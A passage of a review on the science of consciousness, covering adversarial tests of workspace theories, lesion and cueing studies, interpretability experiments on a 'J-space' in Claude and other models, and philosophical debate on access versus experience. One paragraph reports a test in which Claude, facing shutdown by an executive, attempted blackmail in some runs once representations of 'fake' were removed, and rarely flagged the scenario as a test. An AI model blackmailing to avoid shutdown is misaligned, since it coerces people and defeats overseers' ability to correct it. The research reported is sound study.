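| Where does activity reveal what people see? | prefrontal cortex as well as visual areas | best at the back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal activity | prefrontal activity revealed some contents, but added nothing |
| What happens while an image stays on? | brief prefrontal ignition when it appears and when it disappears | activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the image | no prefrontal ignition at the end; lasting activity at 25 of 657 posterior electrodes |
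| Which areas synchronise? | prefrontal cortex with areas for faces or objects, briefly | those same areas with early visual cortex, throughout | the agreed measure supported neither theory |

Using recordings from electrodes at the back of the brain, researchers could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy. Prefrontal electrodes gave about 70%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was similar whether or not the images were relevant to the task. But researchers could not tell from prefrontal activity which face or object a person was looking at. They also could not tell which way a face was turned from prefrontal electrodes or brain scans. Magnetoencephalography identified the direction with 35% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and even that may have been due to a signal leaking from further back in the brain.

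The missing response at the end of each image is the more serious problem for the workspace theory. Its proponents did not expect prefrontal activity to last as long as the image, because they think the brain can store the content silently once it has entered the workspace. But when a blank screen replaces a face, what the person sees changes, so the workspace should have updated. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern of responding both when it appeared and when it disappeared. A search with looser criteria found one electrode that responded at both times, but earlier than predicted. Some electrodes in the visual cortex did show the predicted pattern, so the analysis was able to detect it.

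Integrated information theory also failed a central test, because the visual areas did not stay synchronised while people looked at an image. This failure is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas. The researchers later explored a different measure of coordination and found brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the areas for faces and objects. That fits the workspace theory, but it carries less weight than the test of the prediction made in advance.

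### The workspace theorists' reply

Workspace theorists argued in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* that visible images set off widespread activity at the predicted time, 200 to 800 milliseconds after they appeared, even when the images were irrelevant to the task. They added that people saw every image clearly, so the experiment could not test the theory's most important prediction, about how conscious and unconscious processing differ.

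They are right about the second point. The experiment could show that a proposed mark of consciousness was missing when people were conscious, but not that it was absent when they were unconscious. The first point is weaker, because prefrontal cortex might respond to a picture that is already conscious. The theory's proponents had also agreed beforehand that a missing response when the picture disappeared would count against the theory. They could argue that people were waiting for the next picture and that the blank screen never entered the workspace, but they would then have to explain why people seem to see the picture disappear.

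Workspace theorists could more easily explain the limited content found in prefrontal recordings. Dehaene (2026), in *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, still predicts that workspace activity, including that of prefrontal neurons, contains a complete code for whatever a person is conscious of, even when the person doesn't report it. The electrodes could have missed such a code because each one averages over many neurons. If prefrontal neurons that respond to left-facing heads are mixed with ones that respond to right-facing heads, the average could be the same for both. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they had no recordings from single neurons. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, where such recordings are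 easier to make.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later assessment of the Cogitate results, argues that they reveal more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories. That seems too generous to the workspace theory's prediction of a response when the image disappeared, since the same electrodes responded strongly when it appeared.

### Does prefrontal activity cause seeing?

Recordings can only show that late activity accompanies seeing. Researchers test whether it contributes to seeing by studying people with damage to the areas involved, or by interfering with those areas.

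In 2009 Antoine Del Cul, Dehaene and others tested patients with prefrontal damage on masked digits. The patients needed a longer delay before the mask than healthy people did to see the digit, even when the researchers helped them direct their attention. The damage affected what they said they saw more than how accurately they answered. The prefrontal cortex therefore seems to contribute something to seeing, but these patients could still see. A stricter criterion for saying they had seen the digit would also affect their reports more than their accuracy.

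Cases of more extensive damage have not settled whether consciousness depends on the prefrontal cortex. In 2017 Melanie Boly and colleagues pointed to patients who remained conscious after losing large parts of both frontal lobes. Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied that these patients had kept some of their prefrontal cortex, and that a few patients with no obvious loss of perception are weak evidence when nobody has tested their perception carefully.

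Temporarily disrupting the prefrontal cortex has given inconsistent results. In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to both sides of it. People identified the stimuli as well as before, but their ratings of visibility matched their accuracy less closely. Daniel Bor and colleagues could not reproduce this in 2017. Even if the original result holds, it concerns how well people judge their own perception, which Dehaene distinguishes from global availability.

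Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brains of awake patients with small electric currents. Stimulating the face area of the temporal lobe can make a face appear to warp. Omri Raccah, Ned Block and Kieran Fox reviewed such cases in 2021 and found that stimulating most of the prefrontal cortex rarely changes what patients experience. This may suggest that the prefrontal cortex doesn't supply the content of vision. However, the current activates neurons indiscriminately. If different contents depend on different combinations of intermingled neurons, the current would be unlikely to produce a recognisable content even if the prefrontal cortex did supply them.

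The prefrontal cortex may also act through other areas. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* used recordings from mice to build a model of three regions. In this model, the late wave of activity in the visual cortex that accompanies a report depended on the prefrontal cortex, but only through the parietal cortex, which could block it. If human brains work the same way, lesions or electrical stimulation confined to the prefrontal cortex would be a poor test of a network that also includes the parietal cortex.

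### Cues that arrive after the stimulus

Researchers can also change whether people see something without touching the brain. In 2013 Claire Sergent and colleagues briefly showed a faint striped patch to the left or right of centre. After it disappeared, a cue drew attention to one side. When the cue was on the same side as the patch had been, people detected the patch and identified its tilt more accurately, and they rated it as more visible. The cue still helped when it came 400 milliseconds after the patch.

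The cue made people better at judging the patch's tilt, which a greater willingness to say "yes" cannot explain. The cue came after the first wave of activity in the visual cortex had ended, so something later must have affected what people could report, as the workspace theory predicts. Lamme could answer that people had already experienced the patch and the cue only kept them from forgetting it.

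The experiment shows that a late cue can recover visual detail, but not which brain areas the cue acted on. In Rimsky Robert and colleagues' study, late spoken cues recovered only a word's identity. A cue to a place and a cue to a meaning may each recover only the kind of information it points to.

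## Workspace experiments on artificial neural networks

Researchers can read and overwrite the internal states of an artificial neural network, because those states are lists of numbers. This lets them swap one representation for another and leave everything else unchanged. In people, they can hide a stimulus, record the brain's response or stimulate part of the cortex, but they can almost never make such a swap between conscious contents. Swapping representations in a network lets researchers test whether reports, inferences and other flexible uses depend on one shared representation, as proposed in workspace theory, while routine processing goes on without it.

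Such tests concern what a representation does, not whether the system has experiences. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran many of them on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They take no position on experience, and Anthropic says in its summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), that the results do not show whether Claude feels anything.

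### The Jacobian lens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers that successive layers update. After the last layer, a fixed table converts the numbers into a score for every token that could come next.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states that correspond to words the model could say, whether or not it is about to say them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over all positions in a thousand text samples:

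J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for token t, h_final,t′ is the list in the final layer for token t′, and E is the average. The result is a grid of numbers. If one entry is 0.3, raising a particular number at layer ℓ by 0.1 raises a particular number in the final layer by about 0.03 on average. To read a state, the researchers apply this grid and then the model's own table:

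lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

W_U is the table, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The output is a ranked list of words. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" high in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer, "8".

The method averages across texts because a state may push the model towards a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. A state that does so across many texts is more likely to represent something the model could report.

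The method also gives each token its own pattern of activity, one row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than numbers in the list representing a state, so combining enough patterns could reproduce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the states that can be produced by adding together a few patterns, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the total variation in the model's activity.

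### What the method builds in

The researchers chose the patterns for their effect on words, so a link with report was built in. In one test, Claude had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer", and when the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby". This confirms that the lens works, but it is weak evidence for the workspace theory.

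The way J-space patterns were selected may also explain some of the evidence for broadcasting. In the middle layers, the next processing step amplified these patterns up to about ten times as much as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that many parts of the network read them. But if patterns are picked for a large average effect on the final layer, the layers in between probably amplify them.

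The model also seems to reason with these patterns, which the method does not guarantee. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they used for most experiments. Swapping the unspoken intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers than swapping the answer itself. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, rather than that the "ant" pattern already contained a trace of "6".

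They also built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held only 10–15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer on 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they held the relevant J-space contents fixed, the outside part's figure fell to 6%, so most of its effect had come through the J-space.

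A single swap can also change the answers to several questions, as when replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across 192 attempts with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps produced the right new answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been weak in the J-space, which could mean that the model handles the concept elsewhere or that the lens detects it poorly.

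### Spanish into French

Workspace theory predicts that changing a broadcast content will leave some uses of the same information unaffected. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Spanish passages followed by various tasks, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
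| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, reports and inferences followed the swap on essentially every trial, while results on the last two tasks hardly changed. The model can continue the passage using its Spanish words, without needing a label for the language. This is the kind of separate, well-practised pathway the theory describes.

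"Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks, including those where the swap had no effect. Finding a representation in the workspace therefore does not show that the system is using it. The same caution applies to decoding what a person sees from their prefrontal activity.

Other information enters the J-space only when a task requires it to be there. Claude can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break each line in about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters the line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, it changed the answer from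 "F" to "S".

### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten most active patterns at every token, across a band of middle layers. They spared words the intact model was likely to say next, to avoid simply blocking its answers. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

They then tested Claude on fourteen tasks. It did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, picking the odd one out, and judging sentiment or grammar. On translation, summaries, analogies, trivia and sonnets, it did much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact.

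Difficulty might explain some of this difference, since most of the tasks Claude could still do required only choosing between a few options or copying a phrase from the text. A comparison using the same mathematics problems is more convincing. Removing the J-space did much less harm when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could write down intermediate results instead of holding them internally.

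The trivia result fits the theory poorly, because recalling a fact in one step looks routine, and Gurnee and colleagues count such recall among the automatic tasks. They admit they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a language model if it doesn't need the J-space, but that would make the theory's prediction true by definition.

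J-space contents can affect decisions as well as answers. In one test scenario, Claude learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and Claude had the means to blackmail him. It never tried to in 180 runs. After the researchers removed J-space patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and it described the scenario as a test in its written reasoning in only 3% of runs, down from 71%. So representing the situation as artificial had helped to prevent blackmail, though Claude still declined in most runs after the patterns were removed.

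### Capacity and ignition

About 25 patterns are typically active at once in the middle layers, but they represent fewer separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them soon appeared there, including ones it had not yet read. Together, the patterns seem to have represented the category rather than 80 separate memories. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

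To look for ignition, the researchers blended the input for two country names in varying proportions, so that a sentence mentioned something between France and China, for example. In the early layers, the model's state changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, the state was close to that for one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. With the most ambiguous blends, which country it was closer to depended on the sentence.

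The sharp switch in the J-space resembles the two-way split that Sergent and colleagues found in people listening to faint vowels. But a blend tests only which of two strong contents dominates, whereas ignition in the brain also determines whether a weak stimulus enters the workspace. The switch also appeared in the model's activity as a whole, although it developed somewhat sooner in the J-space.

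### Dehaene and Naccache's commentary

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark. They see close parallels with the human workspace in its limited capacity, wide connections, and role in deliberate reasoning but not in routine processing. They are impressed that training produced this organisation without anyone designing it.

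They also list differences between Claude and the brain. Claude has no dedicated workspace neurons, because the J-space consists of patterns spread over the same units that carry everything else. It also has no feedback loops. Information passes through the layers once for each token, and later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones. Both Gurnee and colleagues and Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a long series of layers might partly substitute for a loop, and the model can also write a result down and read it back. The model has no activity of its own between inputs, so it has no equivalent of the brain's resting patterns, which change in sleep or under anaesthesia. It also lacks a body and lasting memories of its conversations.

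Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in their own theory, but they asked for demanding tests, and Anthropic ran some of them before publication. One test adapts the exclusion task, in which people try not to say a word they have just been shown. Claude read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It was then told either to name the country or to name a different one.

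Removing the "France" pattern from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it from the earlier layers left naming almost intact but made the model fail to avoid "France" about five times as often. People fail in a similar way with masked words. However, to avoid a word, the model has to identify it and then also reject it, so almost any disturbance might harm avoidance more than naming. The comparison with people is convincing only if removing an unrelated pattern does not have the same effect.

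The other test imitates trace conditioning, in which a silent gap separates a tone from a puff of air. The test gave Claude sequences in which the first word determined the last, with a varying number of other words in between. For example, a sequence that started with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache call these results preliminary.

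A person has to retain some trace of the tone during the gap, whereas Claude's attention mechanism can access any earlier word. The longer sequences may be harder for Claude because it has to pick out the relevant word among distractors, not because it has to keep that word active.

Some of the tests they propose would be more decisive. To test for ignition, they suggest showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast to see whether its J-space switches on abruptly while earlier layers respond in proportion to the contrast.

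### Ignoring, relaying or recombining a message

Gurnee and colleagues did not show that Claude contains the separate specialised modules that a workspace is supposed to connect. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built small language models with such modules to find out whether a module that receives a broadcast message computes anything with it.

In their main design, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. Neither can answer "Where is the football?" alone. In the original story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu run the model on the original story but replace the first module's message with the one it sent in the second story. The answer then reveals what the receiving module does:

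- **It ignores the message.** The answer is still "room".
- **It relays the message.** The first module has already worked out the answer to the second story, and the receiver passes it on: "kitchen".
- **It recombines the message with its own memory.** The message indicates Bill, and the receiver looks up where Bill is in the original story: "hospital".

An ordinary swap cannot distinguish relaying from recombining. If Bill were in the hospital in both stories, for example, the two would give the same answer.

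Four models trained on such stories answered 98% of new two-part questions correctly. After the transplant, they gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. To trace how this happened, He and Wu left the transplanted message in place and restored only the request the receiver had originally made to its own memory. The original answer returned in all but one case. Installing only the altered request, without the message, reproduced the effect of the transplant equally often, so the message had changed which record the receiver looked up.

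Two other models had a workspace, but a single module could read all the facts. They answered every question correctly, and transplanting messages from another story changed none of 2,048 answers. Another pair had identical architectures and differed only in their training data. One model relayed the finished answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other recombined in all 512. Both failed when the workspace was shut off, and an ordinary swap affected both in the same way.

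So a system can have a broadcast channel, and even depend on it, without using it as the theory describes. Relaying is unlikely to explain the France-to-China swap in Claude, because the same pattern led to different answers to different questions. The pattern also came from an average over many texts, rather than from a run in which the model had already worked out China's capital. But the question remains open, because nobody has yet applied the full test to the J-space, which He and Wu name as a natural next target.

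Their results also show that a model can use a workspace even when removing it has little effect. They gave two models a second route between the modules. Shutting off the workspace reduced these models' correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, but transplanting a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined one. Some tasks that Claude can do without its J-space may therefore still use it when it is available. The Spanish-to-French experiment is better evidence than the removal experiments that some tasks bypass the J-space, because it changed the J-space's content without shutting it off.

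### Models that also see pictures

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to models that take both images and text. They showed a model 100 scenes and asked about three objects in each, without naming them. In the middle layers, the name of the object being asked about tended to rank above the names of the other two, even though the picture had not changed. The effect was much smaller with a plain grey image, so the questions mostly selected information from the scene. The same pattern appeared in nine models from three families.

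The researchers then changed the country represented in the model's internal state while it processed a flag. In one example, swapping the patterns for the names "Canada" and "Australia" changed the model's answer about which country the flag represented, but the model still gave the capital as Ottawa. When they replaced the set of 25 patterns for Canada, which included "Canadian" and "maple" as well as the country's name, with the set for Australia, the model gave the capital as Canberra.

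The original lens is limited because it has only one pattern per token. Gurnee and colleagues found that it registered "blackmail" only as "black", because the model splits the word into parts. They built an experimental version for longer words and names. When they used it to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven", Claude changed its answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

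Huang and Wang chose their larger sets of patterns to reproduce what distinguished the model's state for one country from its state for others. As a set grows, replacing it comes closer to copying the entire state, and copying the entire state changed every answer in their tests. Success with a large set is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses a small, reportable part of its activity.

Huang and Wang also tested whether the country patterns were sufficient and necessary for naming the capital. When they copied 35 patterns from a run with the flag into a run with a grey image, the model named the correct capital about 85% of the time. But when they removed the same patterns from the run with the flag, the model usually still answered correctly. The patterns were both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases. The models must have had other ways to reach the answer, and in all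 three families the larger models depended less on the patterns.

### Who did what to whom

A person who sees a doctor treat a nurse is aware of the doctor, the nurse and the treatment, and also of who treated whom. The lens produces only a list of words, and Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space also represents how the concepts are related.

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space part of a model's activity carries information about who did what in a sentence. They gave three openly available models sentences that contained the same people in reversed roles, and trained a simple program to identify from the model's activity who had acted, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right about 98% of the time using all the activity at the end of the sentence, but only 57–59% of the time using the J-space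 part. It was slightly more accurate using a random part of the same size (59–64%).

The 98% figure should be treated with some caution, because the program did worse than chance when the researchers trained it on some pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested it on a new one. It probably learned something about particular people rather than a general code for who performs the action. Still, the J-space contained little of even that information.

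Interventions gave less consistent results. Removing the J-space patterns at the word for one of the people lowered one model's accuracy about roles from 99% to 74%, but the model could still identify which person matched a description. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles. The first model was larger than one of the others and was the only one trained to follow instructions, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

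Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by pushing the model's state towards "the one who acted" or "the one acted upon". In two models this shifted the answers, but it did not change who the model treated as having acted any more than control pushes did. The edits may have been too weak. In a check on all three models, swapping one person for another in the J-space changed the probability of the second person's name by less than half a percentage point, when they had required 5 points. They edited only one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues usually edited a band of layers.

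The evidence that the lens misses who did what is therefore stronger than the evidence that the models reason about roles without using the J-space. If the models do keep this information elsewhere and use it flexibly, the J-space is only part of their workspace.

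## What the findings imply for functional accounts of consciousness

Interventions on a language model can reveal what a representation does, but they leave open whether the model experiences anything. Experiments on people seem to offer more, because people report experiences as well as using information. Many researchers therefore argue from the differences between seen and unseen stimuli to a functional account of consciousness, roughly in these steps:

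1. People who consciously see a stimulus can report it, avoid the response it suggests, keep it in mind and reason with it.
2. People who do not consciously see the same stimulus can do little or none of this.
3. Consciousness therefore makes these abilities possible.
4. Once we have explained these abilities, nothing more needs explaining, so being conscious just is being available for such uses.

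Weak signals and undetected glimpses cast doubt on step 2. Even if better experiments removed both problems, steps 3 and 4 would still need an argument. Someone could also accept step 3 and reject step 4, because one thing can make another possible without being the same thing, as the heart does with circulation.

### Block's objection

Block objects to step 3. Imagine a blindsight patient facing a screen with a vertical line in the blind part of the visual field. His argument runs like this:

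1. The patient's brain registers the line, but the patient cannot use it as a reason for saying or doing anything.
2. The patient has no experience of the line, if we take the patient's word for it.
3. The patient also has no access to the line, because the information does not reach the systems that control reasoning and deliberate action.
4. The missing access is enough to explain the missing abilities, since nobody can reason with information that never reaches reasoning.
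5. The missing experience may therefore have made no difference.

Masked words raise the same problem, because a mask removes both experience and access. Block allows that the patient may lack access because experience is missing, which he calls a bold hypothesis, not a fallacy. But access might instead produce experience, or some other process might produce both. The fallacy is to notice that "consciousness" is missing and then attribute the functions of access to experience.

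Block finds the same mistake in arguments about epilepsy. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described patients who kept walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, but mechanically. The philosopher John Searle took these patients to be totally unconscious and concluded that consciousness makes behaviour flexible and creative. Block replies that nobody had shown that they lacked experience. A patient who threads his way through a crowd may see the people as vividly as ever. Penfield's descriptions mention poor planning and decisions but not a loss of sensation.

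### Superblindsight

Block also imagines a case he calls superblindsight, in which someone has access but no experience. Real blindsight patients usually need a prompt before they guess, but this imagined patient has learned to prompt himself, so the right answer simply comes to mind. He might say that he doesn't see the horizontal line on his left but knows it is there, much as some people just know what time it is. He could then reason from this knowledge and act on it.

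The man's thought about the line may well be conscious in both senses. Block's point is about the visual state that gave rise to the thought. The content of that state is available for reasoning and action, but there is nothing it is like for the man to be in it.

The case is imaginary, and Block finds it striking that he could not confirm any of the reports of similar cases he followed up. If access could easily occur without experience, someone with brain damage should probably have shown it by now. He suggests that experience may help carry information to the systems that reason, as the liquid in a hydraulic computer carries its signals. An electrical computer could do the same calculations, but the liquid would still have a function in the hydraulic one.

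The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks Block mistakes differences of degree for a difference in kind. *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that states vary in how rich their content is and how much influence they have. This is a good reply to the example as Block tells it. The superblindsight patient knows only that there is a horizontal line, while someone who sees a line also takes in its length, colour and exact position. The example would rule out Dennett's explanation only if the patient knew all of that too and still denied seeing anything. It is much harder to imagine such a patient, or to be sure that the denial would be true.

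### Is anything left over?

Dehaene and Naccache defend step 4 by identifying a conscious state with globally available information. On their view, experience is nothing more than access, so Block's question about what experience does in addition to access has no answer. Dennett, in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2001), warns even sympathetic theorists against treating global accessibility as the cause of consciousness. He compares consciousness to fame, since a singer whom millions of people know needs no further property to be famous.

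Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, accepts that the workspace theory suits someone who identifies consciousness with a functional role. He contrasts that view with the view that consciousness is the biological process that fills the role in people. The difference is like that between a painkiller and aspirin, since another molecule that relieves pain equally well is a painkiller but not aspirin.

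Experiments on seen and unseen stimuli cannot show which of these views is right. The role and the biological process that fills it are both present when a person sees a word, and both are missing or much weaker when a mask hides the word. The views differ only about systems that fill the role in some other way, such as machines, and there is no agreed test for experience in such systems.

### An experiment that could not refute anything

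Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), argue that theories that separate experience from function lie outside science. They ask us to imagine surgeons who cut every connection from the brain's colour areas to the areas that control language, memory, attention and decisions. The colour areas still work normally, and the patient then looks at a red apple.

The patient can recognise the apple but says that it has no colour. If red used to make the patient tense, it no longer does, because that reaction would be an effect of the colour information. Yet a theory that locates colour experience in these areas implies that the patient still experiences red. Cohen and Dennett ask what could count against such a theory if the patient's own denial doesn't.

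They add that connecting a loudspeaker to the colour areas would not help, because those areas cannot choose a thought or put it into words. Connecting the areas to systems that can do so might produce reports of red, but it would also restore the missing functions. Their view does not make behaviour necessary for consciousness, however. A completely paralysed person can still attend to a sound and remember it, and so has the functions that matter.

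Phillips (*In defense of a distinction*, 2026) replies that Block claims only that people can have an experience whose content is not available for reasoning, report and the rational control of action. This claim allows the experience to influence behaviour in other ways. For example, someone absorbed in conversation might become irritable because of a drill outside without being able to say why. Researchers could look for such effects, although they would still have to show that the person had experienced the noise.

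The apple case also creates a problem for Cohen and Dennett. The parts of the brain that produce the patient's denial no longer receive colour information, so we should expect the denial whether or not the isolated areas support an experience. The claim that the patient does not experience red is therefore as untestable by report as the claim that the patient does. One could still prefer Cohen and Dennett's view because it is simpler, or because a theory that works well in ordinary cases supports it, but defenders of isolated experience can also appeal to theories.

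### Sperling's letters

The best-known evidence that people experience more than they can access comes from an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. He flashed groups of letters, for instance three rows of three, for about 50 milliseconds. People typically said they had seen all or most of the letters but could name only about half.

Sperling then sounded a tone immediately after the letters disappeared. A high tone meant that people should name the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. People could usually name every letter in whichever row the tone indicated, but then hardly any of the others.

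Participants didn't know in advance which row the tone would indicate, so their performance on that row works like a random sample of the whole display. If only four or five of the nine letters had still been available, spread evenly across the rows, participants should have named one or two of the three letters in the indicated row. They usually named all three, so nearly all nine letters must have been available when the tone sounded.

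Block accepts what people say they see. When he does the task himself, he seems to see all the letters at once, as specific letters or at least specific shapes rather than a blur. He thinks people experience all the letters but have access to only some.

Cohen and Dennett accept the same scores but draw the opposite conclusion. They think the brain briefly stores the letters' identities unconsciously. In their view, before the tone, people are conscious of the few letters they attend to and of the presence of others they cannot identify. The tone then directs attention to one row, and the letters in that row become conscious before the store fades.

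They support this with experiments in which people overestimate how much detail they see. When researchers replaced some of the letters in such a display with meaningless letter-like shapes, people still said they had seen only letters. In another experiment, people read from a screen on which every word except the one they were looking at had turned into a row of Xs. They noticed nothing odd, though readers notice at once if the rest of the screen is blank. They seem to have been aware of other text, but not of which letters it contained.

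These results make it risky to trust people who say they saw every letter. They are weaker evidence against Block's more cautious claim about shapes, because a person might experience the exact shape of a false letter but fail to recognise that it isn't a real one, especially if they expect only real letters.

The size of the gap between experience and access also depends on how access is defined. Block defines it as being ready for use. In Sperling's experiment, people could have named the letters in any row if the right tone had sounded, so each letter was accessible even though all nine together were not. Block's claim concerns the whole set, so the gap is narrower than "people experience things they cannot access" suggests. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, denies that Sperling's results, the drill or superblindsight show that either experience or access occurs without the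 other.

In *Experiencing without knowing?*, Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) looked more directly for cases in which people deny an experience while they are supposedly having it and later report that they had it. This is close to Block's story of the drill, and again a later report cannot show whether people had the experience at the time.

### Two conditions instead of two kinds

Liad Mudrik, one of the researchers behind that experiment, has since argued against dividing consciousness in two. Mudrik and colleagues propose that a state is conscious only if the brain both organises its content in a way that could give it a particular feel and gives other systems access to that content. On this definition, nobody experiences Sperling's letters without access to them. People may still have access to more letters than they can name, because limits on memory or language could restrict what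 they name without restricting what they see.

Mudrik and colleagues hope that theories that now compete can be reconciled. The visual areas might organise the content of experience, as Lamme's theory and integrated information theory propose, while broadcasting or self-monitoring provides access to it. As a precedent, they point to two theories of colour vision that were rivals until researchers found that each described a different stage of the same process.

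Phillips calls the proposal "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace". Block can restate his distinction as two conditions without changing anything important, and still claim that a state could meet only the condition for experience. Calling such a state "potentially" phenomenal means only that researchers would need a new term for the possibility they have been arguing about, not that the state lacks experience.

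Phillips is right that a definition cannot settle what people experienced before Sperling's tone. The proposal does not justify step 3 either. Mudrik and colleagues say that conscious states have functions because they involve access, and they allow that access alone may account for all of them. Their definition therefore guarantees that consciousness does something, but leaves open whether its felt quality contributes anything.

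### What might consciousness add?

Workspace theorists think consciousness adds broadcasting, but David Rosenthal, a philosopher who developed one of the main higher-order theories, thinks it adds little or nothing. In his theory, a perception becomes conscious when the person also has a thought, not based on observation or inference, that they are having that perception. On this view, the perception can have most of its effects without the further thought. If a driver's perception of a red light is good enough to guide a decision to brake, being aware of the perception does not make it much more useful.

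The psychologist Max Velmans argued in 1991 that consciousness results from focused attention but plays no part in processing information. *The biological function of consciousness* (Earl, 2014) summarises the review on which he based this. Velmans covered attention, learning, memory, planning, creativity and voluntary action, and in each case found that people are unaware of the processing itself. For example, they learn exactly what they are going to say only once they have said it.

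Earl describes another experiment that seems to support this. Hansen and Skavensky swung a hammer at a spot where a light had briefly flashed. When the flash came during a rapid eye movement, they did not consciously see it, yet they hit the spot as quickly and accurately as when they saw it. They therefore did not need to experience the light to aim the hammer. But Earl rejects Velmans's conclusion. He agrees that consciousness carries out no processing and proposes that it supplies the information for a separate mechanism, which produces flexible responses when habits are not enough.

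In *Evidence against epiphenomenalism* (1991), Block makes a related point against Velmans. Epiphenomenalism here is the view that consciousness has no more effect on the brain's processing than the colour of the wires has on a computer's calculations. Block says that even if every process Velmans considered can happen without consciousness, consciousness may still contribute to it when present, just as a business degree may help some people get rich even though others do so without one.

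Block then compares two simple models of the mind. In one, information from specialised systems has to become conscious before it can reach the system that controls reasoning and deliberate action. In the other, the information reaches that system directly and may then pass to consciousness, which sends nothing back. The second model allows information to guide deliberate reasoning without becoming conscious, as in what Block later called superblindsight. Velmans had found no convincing example of this, which Block counts as evidence for the first model.

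It is fairly weak evidence, as Block himself says. The second model allows superblindsight but does not predict it, because the controlling system might always pass its information on. Block's other argument is better. People talk about their experiences, and if experience had no effects, it could not be a cause of what they say. Ludwig (2022), in *The Functional Contributions of Consciousness*, adds that epiphenomenalism would make the scientific study of consciousness hopeless.

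Those who reject epiphenomenalism have to explain how experience can affect a physical brain. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) describes a problem that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised. If the brain's physical state is already enough to produce a movement, a separate mental cause seems unnecessary. Functionalists can reply that experience consists in what the brain is doing, so it is not a separate cause. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi instead argue that physical laws describe how states change without specifying what causes what, so a description in terms of mental causes need not conflict with a physical one.

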